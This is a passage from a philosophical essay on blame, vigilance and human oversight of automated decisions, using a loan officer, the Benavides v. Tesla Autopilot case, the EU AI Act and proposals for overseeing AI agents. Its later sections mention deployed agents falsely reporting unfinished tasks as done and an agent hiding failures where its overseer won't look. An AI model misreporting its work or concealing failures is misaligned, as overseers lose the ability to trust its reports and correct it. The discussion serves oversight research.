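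They reply that luck is a problem for nearly every theory that bases responsibility on control, and that defenders of such theories have ways to deal with it. They also suggest that self-control is a good that people can ordinarily have only if they tolerate some luck. Someone who wants others to treat her as a reliable lender has to accept criticism when she fails, even if she was unlucky. By accepting it, she signals that she does have the ability in question.

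This explains why people have reason to accept blame, but not why they deserve it. A better reply may be that Randy and the officer could have changed their odds, whereas Faye had no reason to try. Randy could have set a reminder, and the officer could have stuck a note on her monitor. But this reply brings back some of the difficulties of tracing, because the blame now seems to rest on an earlier failure to take precautions, which may also have been unwitting.

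### Three versions of the loan officer

In the first version, the screen shows a warning beside the score that the system has seen few applicants with career breaks. The officer has twelve minutes for the file, and the letter is one click away. She refuses the loan without taking in the warning. She was able to notice it, the facts were accessible, and looking was part of her job, so she is to blame unless she has some other excuse, such as a sudden illness. If she read the warning and clicked "refuse" anyway, knowing that she might be wronging someone, the omission was not unwitting. In Murray's terms she was reckless, not negligent, because a reckless person is aware of the risk she takes.

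In the second version, a credit agency has mixed up two men with the same name, and nothing in the file contradicts the score. The officer is in much the same position as Faye. Unlike Faye, she knows that about two of the day's 40 recommendations are wrong, but not which two, and she couldn't investigate all 40 thoroughly in a day. She would be easier to blame if she knew that this agency often confused people and that she could confirm an identity in a minute.

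In the third version, the bank gives her thirty seconds per file, so she decides 960 files in an eight-hour day, 48 of them with wrong recommendations. The letters are still one click away and she is as competent as before, but she has too little time to check them properly. The bank can't reasonably demand that she catch these errors, so the blame belongs mainly to whoever set the pace. The Polish employment advisers whose managers prohibited overrides had a similar excuse, even when they noticed that a category was wrong.

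Most real workplaces allow between thirty seconds and twelve minutes. An officer with three minutes might reasonably be expected to open letters but not to work through bank statements. She might also be to blame for something else, such as assuring her manager that three minutes were plenty when she knew they weren't.

### Weak automation bias as negligence

Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar verdict on weak automation bias, in which a person follows a system without consulting accessible evidence against it. They regard it as negligence when the stakes are high, because the person, though she means no harm, exposes others to a risk she could have avoided, and she should have known better given her role and the evidence available to her. By that standard, the officer in the first version was negligent, but the officer in the third was not, because thirty seconds was too little time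 to consult the letter.

It is harder to call operators negligent when their evidence of a problem concerns the system in general. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators had followed the system's threat classification although they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. They therefore had reason to doubt the system, but whether they were negligent also depends on how long they had to decide and whether they could identify the aircraft another way.

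People's expectations about blame can make them more likely to defer to an automated system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour very reliably but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Doctors who want to depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that advises on prescribing, may fear being marked as "overprescribers" and even losing their licence. An institution that punishes people only for errors made when overriding a system gives them a reason not to look for the system's errors.

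### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also shift from the system to the person using it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

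The loan officer who has thirty seconds for each file could easily end up in this position. Her name is on all 960 decisions, so when a refused applicant complains, the bank can say that a trained employee reviewed the file and had the authority to approve the loan. That would be true, but it would leave out that the bank gave her no time to use that authority.

But not everyone blamed for an accident involving automation is a moral crumple zone. The officer who had twelve minutes and a visible warning deserves some blame, even if the system's designers do too. To decide whether a person is absorbing someone else's blame, we need to judge how much she deserves herself, and Murray and Vargas's conditions offer a way to do this.

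### A driver, a dropped phone and Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's limit of 45 miles per hour on that road, and was driving at 62. He dropped his phone, and when he reached down for it, the car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

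McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He also said he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings.

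The facts also supported the case against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the company let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse but had not significantly restricted his access. The US road safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading.

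Whether Autopilot caused McGee's inattention is less certain. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. This suggests that most understood the system's limits, but 7% is a lot when a misunderstanding can be fatal.

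In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, though McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla must pay this share plus $200 million in punitive damages.

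Tesla asked for a new trial or a much smaller award (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the plaintiffs argue that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026 Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

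Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not owe punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and because Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The first point is weak as a moral argument, because someone with a smaller part in a harm can still deserve punishment if what they did was bad enough. The court will have to decide the second point under Florida law.

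McGee was more than a moral crumple zone. He could watch the road, nothing blocked his view, and he knew what his job was. He also chose to reach for the phone, so his lapse was not entirely unwitting. But the plaintiffs say he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. If he did, he may not have realized how great a risk he was taking, and Tesla could share the blame for that. The 23 strikeouts count against both McGee and Tesla, since they gave both the same evidence that he was not paying attention. If the jury had blamed McGee for the whole crash, he would have taken Tesla's share of the blame as well as his own.

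### Answering without being at fault

The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because the court needed to divide the damages. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that another kind of responsibility, which they call strict moral answerability, does not divide this way. It applies to a person who sets an AI agent to work. If the agent causes a kind of harm that her role required her to guard against, she owes an account of what happened, even if neither she nor anyone else was at fault. "Strict" comes from the law, where people can be liable for some offences without intention, recklessness or negligence.

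Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Over several weeks the agent declines so many meetings that it cuts a student off from supervision. The student is entitled to ask her why. She might justify what happened by showing that the declined meetings were less urgent than the work that replaced them. Or she might excuse it by admitting that her instructions were inadequate but explaining that she could not have been expected to see the gap. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

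The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by Kiener, who distinguishes the opportunity to prevent a particular harm from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The head of the group could not foresee every way the agent might leak a confidential draft, but she could restrict what it sends out and review what it has done. She had this earlier opportunity even if she used it perfectly.

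Someone who took every sensible precaution may be the best person to explain the harm without being responsible for it. The difference may matter little to the student, who needs an explanation either way. It matters more if people hear a demand for an explanation as an accusation, which they often do. Strict answerability also doesn't settle who should pay compensation.

Baum and colleagues are writing about AI agents, but their idea also applies to the man whose credit record contained someone else's missed payments. Even if nobody at the bank was careless, the bank chose the scoring system and relied on the agency's reports, so it owes him an explanation of why it did so and what it does to catch mistaken identities. The officer may owe him one too, since she made the decision. Baum and colleagues hold that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so her explanation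 doesn't reduce what the bank owes him.

This could help to protect people from becoming moral crumple zones. If the officer who missed a letter has to explain why, she can truthfully say that she had only thirty seconds, and the managers who set that pace can then be asked to explain it. But this works only if someone does ask them. If the bank questions only the officer, it makes her answer for its decision about the pace as well as for her own decision.

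## What vigilance adds to the debate about human oversight

A bank that gives its loan officer thirty seconds per file can still truthfully say that a human reviews every decision. Many rules and company policies rely on human review to limit harm from AI systems, and the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard.

### What Article 14 requires

The amended rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the loan officer's scoring system would normally be covered.

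Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

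The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person would independently catch 60% of false matches, only 16% would get past both. More would get through if each relied on the other. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of risk in a hiring process with two designated overseers, because the division of responsibility between them was unclear.

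As Baum and colleagues explain, Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, and to take measures to ensure that its staff follow the provider's instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes this division of duties. It argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

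The criticism applies to the loan officer's case. The provider can warn her that the system handles career breaks badly, but the bank decides how long she has to read the warning. Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have. Awareness is also a modest aim, since faulty advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained to evaluate it critically.

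### When the rule takes effect

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

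The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's implementation timeline, *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The amended law also exempts many older systems. If the bank's scoring system is in service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The same regulation softened a general duty on providers and deployers, who used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy and now only have to take measures to support its development.

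### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that the policies can therefore do harm by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid answering for the harm. Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and the public would then review the case through a democratic process.

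Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not let providers use a human reviewer to excuse a bad system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy and data quality, among others, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which is close to what Green says other policies assume. But this reply depends on enforcement, and regulators will find it hard to enforce effective oversight without an agreed way to measure it.

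Newer evidence supports Green's claim about people's abilities, but not in its most general form. On average, people working with AI do worse than whichever of the two performs better alone, and reviewers of AI-written code may look less closely as they gain experience. Yet the physicians answering questions about skin conditions nearly always resisted a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant, and warnings about individual recommendations seem to have helped other physicians. People can catch errors under some conditions, so it is reasonable to ask an organisation that relies on them to show that it has created those conditions.

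Green's other claim is that oversight policies legitimize bad systems. Experiments on accuracy can't settle this, because the claim concerns how organisations and the public treat a human reviewer. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The Polish employment offices are a good example of the danger, because many advisers there could override the algorithm in theory but not in practice.

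### Four things that "a human in the loop" can mean

The phrase "human in the loop" can mean that a person is present, that she has the authority to intervene, that she is able to detect errors, or that she is actually vigilant. These can come apart, and each failure calls for a different remedy:

| | A case where it is missing | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence** | The bank sends out refusals that no employee has seen. | Assign a reviewer. |
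| **Authority** | A manager prohibits an adviser from changing the algorithm's category. | Let the adviser override it. |
| **Ability to detect errors** | The officer has thirty seconds per file. | Give her more time. |
| **Vigilance** | The officer has twelve minutes but never thinks of opening the letter. | Have her decide before she sees the score. |

A bank that confuses these failures can easily choose the wrong remedy. It might train advisers about automation bias when they aren't allowed to override anything, or give a stop button to officers who never notice a reason to press it.

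*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who say an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize risks, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. "Self-control" here means being in charge of one's own conduct, for example by not being drunk or exhausted. An officer could meet these four conditions and still not think of the applicant's parental leave. On Murray's broader account of self-control, that lapse is itself a failure of control, even if the officer is sober, rested and motivated.

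The distinction between ability and vigilance also helps show who has a duty to act. People cannot be vigilant about facts they cannot reach, so if the file leaves out the letter or the pace leaves no time to read it, the duty falls on whoever designed the file or set the pace. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and should not appoint overseers who benefit when the AI's output is approved. An officer who earns a bonus for every completed file has a reason not to open letters, however well the screen presents them.

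Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had to work out for themselves how to oversee an AI system's grading. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some also preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor guide to where the mistakes are. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't establish which approach catches the most errors, but it suggests that telling people to "review the output" leaves much of the job undefined.

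### Testing what an overseer would notice

Vigilance depends on what a person would notice if something went wrong, so an organisation can't establish it from a signature or a record of overrides. Suppose two officers each handle 200 recommendations a week, ten of them wrong, and each overrides ten. The first overrides exactly the ten wrong ones, while the second picks at random and catches, on average, one error every two weeks. Both have an override rate of 5%. A third officer, using a system that made no mistakes that week, might override nothing and be as vigilant as the first.

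A better test is to count both the planted errors she catches and the correct recommendations she rejects. If the bank planted only obvious mistakes, such as the misspelt numbers that most people caught in the emissions-report experiment, it could conclude that its officers were excellent even if they missed every letter about parental leave.

The test also needs more cases than a manager might expect. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her observed hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval still runs from about 50% to 70%. Such tests are therefore better for judging a whole team's working conditions than for ranking individuals.

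Mitchell and colleagues suggest some signs that are easier to monitor. Reviews may get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or take no longer when an agent's work becomes more complex. People may disagree with the agent less often over time, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher. These signs justify a closer look, but they are ambiguous. A reviewer who gets faster may have become careless, or may have learned where to look, as with the reviewers of AI-written code. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a measure can stop being informative once people are judged by it. For example, an officer who knows that her employer counts requests for information can request documents she never reads.

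### Preconditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Overseers have to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available, overseers can detect it, and they interpret it correctly. To intervene, overseers must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and a suitable intervention must be feasible.

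In the loan officer's case, the bank would have to put the letter in the file, give her time to find it, and make sure she understands how leave affects annual income. It would also have to keep the paperwork for approving the loan short enough that she can finish her other files. This checklist is more useful for setting up her job than the concept of vigilance, which doesn't cover what should be on her screen.

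Vigilance adds a distinction between having these preconditions and using them. All five could be in place on Tuesday afternoon, and the officer might still forget her resolution to look twice at career breaks. Gaube and colleagues could correctly describe this as a failure to detect or interpret the information, but that would not explain how someone with the right information and skills came to miss it. Murray and Vargas's account does explain it, because it includes keeping a plan active over time and having it come to mind at the right moment.

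The two accounts also value oversight for different reasons. Gaube and colleagues are mainly concerned with risk, so their definition of effectiveness gives no reason to prefer the officer to an equally effective automated check. If vigilance is part of self-governance, there may be such a reason. Risk rightly comes first in most regulation, because the law has to protect applicants whether or not officers find their work meaningful.

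### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, whose name does not refer to the AI Act. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later defined it more precisely, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

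As Baum and colleagues explain, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour varies systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

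Tracking closely resembles the idea that a person's conduct is self-governed when it would change if her commitments changed. The main difference is that tracking can come from the machine. Suppose the provider corrects the scoring system so that it uses current salary for applicants returning from leave. Its recommendations now track the bank's reasons better, although the officer is no more vigilant. Conversely, a vigilant officer can notice every letter but work for a manager who forbids overrides, so the bank's decisions don't respond to what she notices.

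When a system only gives advice, the loan officer is part of the process that has to track the right reasons. If the score ignores parental leave, the bank's final decisions can still take it into account, but only if she does. Her vigilance is therefore one way to restore tracking when the software misses a relevant reason. Tracing doesn't require her to be vigilant, because the person who understands the system could be an engineer who never sees a loan application.

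It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. The bank may want few defaults, the officer may want to treat applicants fairly, and the applicant may want a chance to explain. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues answer this by looking at the role of the person who delegates the task, since a supervisor has reasons to protect her students that an unrelated person lacks. This helps less at the bank, where managers choose the system and the officer has to work with it, because her role may give her reasons that conflict with the managers' reasons.

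### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

AI agents are harder to oversee because they take many steps between contacts with their user. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether the agent's plans and actions are safe. They extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that doing this for long makes her worse at it. They conclude that current ways of building and deploying agents undermine the oversight they need, and that developers should take the needs of overseers as seriously as the agents' capabilities.

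Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize while its plan is still unfolding. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but people still need skill and attention to use them, and no interface can prevent fatigue during a long session. Some also expect better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, while the oversight rules and safety frameworks concern systems in use now.

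These replies are reasonable, but the claim that overseeing degrades the overseer combines effects that are not equally well supported. There is strong evidence that attention fades during monitoring, but the evidence that professionals lose skills through using AI is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early findings that people who used a language model to write essays had reduced brain connectivity. This is weak evidence of a lasting loss, because a brain may do less only while it has help.

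The differences matter because a short break may restore a tired user's attention, but she still won't know what the agent did while she was away. To find out, she needs a reliable account of its actions, and if she has lost the skill to judge them, she also needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of what it did. This check is important because an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

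### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues want people to do more of their oversight before an agent starts work. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of pieces of correspondence an hour. At 30 an hour, it would handle 240 in an eight-hour day. Checking each for a minute would take her four hours, so she would gain little by delegating.

Reviewing only overall results can miss serious problems. In Baum and colleagues' example, students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when the agent has already promised the time to journalists and collaborators. Each refusal has a good reason, but together they leave students without supervision. The agent may also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a reasonable claim to see it, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than its user would allow.

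Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons that bear directly on one action, such as a calendar clash, from more distant ones, such as a user's commitment to her students. An agent can respond well to the first kind and still neglect the second. They therefore propose that the user write a "normative agenda" before the agent begins. It would set out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After each period of work, she would inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda.

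For example, she might tell the agent to keep up with her correspondence, never to forward unpublished work without permission, to give weight to her duty to supervise students, and to consult her before declining a second request from the same student within two weeks. Her role already supplies many of the rules, so she does not have to invent them all. But she cannot foresee every exception. The agent may decline unsolicited media requests by default, but one might come from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist.

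She needs less vigilance while the agent is working, but she still needs it at other times, such as when she writes the agenda. No student is complaining yet, so her commitment to supervision has to come to mind without a cue. She could test a draft agenda on simulated correspondence, as Baum and colleagues suggest, but the simulation will help only if it includes students who ask at short notice.

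Conditions for escalation also have to fit the way things go wrong. A rule that the agent should consult her whenever it is uncertain would probably miss the student problem, because the agent has a clear reason for every refusal and may not be uncertain about any. If she adds too many conditions, the agent will interrupt her all day and she may start approving requests without reading them. When it does consult her, she has to consider the request more carefully than a routine message.

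Inspection depends just as much on what she thinks of looking for. Suppose the agent handled 40 meeting requests in a week:

| | Requests | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| **From students** | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| **From others** | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| **Total** | 40 | 16 (40%) |

A 40% refusal rate may look sensible for a busy researcher if she sees only the total. Sorting the requests by time of day might not reveal a problem either. The problem becomes obvious once she separates students' requests from the rest, but she is likely to do that only if she remembers what she owes students. She could have software produce this breakdown every week, so that she has to think of it only once.

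Like the investor who binds herself to an adviser, she now directs her vigilance at the arrangement rather than at every decision. This is a good reason to think the agent's decisions can remain hers. But Baum and colleagues recognize that an agenda and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", producing documents without changing what the agent does. They cite a study in which some deployed agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Their proposal therefore also requires agents that follow the agenda and leave records a person can check. If developers can't yet provide this for high-risk uses, Baum and colleagues think organisations should wait to deploy such agents.

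They argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14, but it can't fully replace intervention. Overseers must still be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation and to stop the system, so an agenda written in advance would not be enough alone.

### Supporting the overseer, moving the check or removing it

People have drawn different conclusions from the weaknesses of human oversight. One could try to make individual overseers more vigilant, rely mainly on institutions (as Green recommends), or stop asking people to check decisions when their checks make the results worse.

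The case for relying on the individual is strongest when she has information that the system lacks. The officer can learn from the letter that this applicant is back on full salary, which no statistic about the scoring system would show. She can also respond to considerations that nobody thought to put into a rule. But she needs time, practice and feedback, and even then she will miss some errors and reject some correct recommendations.

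Institutions are better than individuals at finding errors that become visible only across many cases. Suppose 2% of a bank's files concern people who recently returned from leave. An officer who handles 200 files a week sees four of these. If the system recommends refusing half of these applicants when it should refuse a quarter, she can expect two refusals instead of one, which she could put down to chance. A bank with 50 such officers sees 200 of these files a week, and about 100 refusals instead of 50. Gaube and colleagues account for this by adding "systemic" and "compliance" oversight to the monitoring of individual decisions, in which developers or compliance officers look at patterns over time and can have the system retrained or restricted.

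But an institution notices a pattern only if someone in it records the right information and thinks to examine it. If the bank doesn't record career breaks, the pattern in its 200 files won't be visible. It may start recording them because an officer keeps finding the same kind of letter. Green's proposal therefore moves much of the need for vigilance to the institution but doesn't remove it. Institutions can lapse too, and a committee that approves a system each year by reading the provider's summary is not much more vigilant than an officer who clicks "refuse".

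The argument for removing the human check is that it sometimes adds more errors than it catches, as it did when the loan officer checked all 40 files. If a test in a real bank gave the same result, it would be hard to tell applicants wrongly refused because of the check that it was there to protect them. Removing the check would also make it harder for the bank to blame an officer for decisions she had no real chance to correct.

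Fairness matters as well as accuracy. The system's errors might fall mainly on people who have been on parental leave, while the officer's mistaken overrides are spread among all applicants. Removing her could then reduce total errors and still make lending less fair. A poor result may also be a reason to change how the human is involved rather than to remove them. The officer improved on the system's results when she checked only the flagged files. Article 14 will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but the measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. This does not obviously require someone to review every decision.

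These proposals are largely compatible because they address different errors. The bank could examine refusals by group, send files with warning signs to an officer who has time to read them, and leave the rest to the system, apart from a random sample. The main disagreement is over who should have to show that a human check works. Green puts this burden on the organisation that wants to rely on the check, and the evidence favours that view. An organisation can plant errors, measure the results and change the working conditions, whereas an applicant cannot find out whether the person who signed her refusal would have noticed a mistake.

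### The people decided about

The person subject to a decision has more at stake than the person overseeing it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the judge, doctor or recruiter who uses the system. Ji argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

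The objection also applies to the argument from self-governance. An officer who governs her own decisions may still decide badly for someone else, and it would be strange to protect her autonomy at the expense of the applicant's. If the applicant wants the loan to start a business, the refusal may affect the applicant's ability to live by her own values far more than the officer's.

Beyond individual refusals, Ji is concerned that scores and recommendations can influence which futures seem realistic. Someone whom banks repeatedly rate as a poor risk may stop planning a business. A right to appeal would not help a person who never applies, and even a perfectly vigilant officer would not see the harm, because no application would reach her. Ji's argument is philosophical and supported by examples rather than by measurements of how often this happens.

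For people who do apply, the objection also suggests a practical improvement. The bank could tell them what counts against them before it decides. The applicant who was on leave could then explain why her income was low last year and point to the letter. The man whose credit record contains someone else's missed payments could say at once that they aren't his, which no officer could tell from the file.

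The bank would still need its own checks because some applicants won't understand the explanation or have time to respond, and those with the least money and help may find it hardest. The bank would also have to give someone the time and authority to act on what applicants say, or their replies would go unread like the letter.
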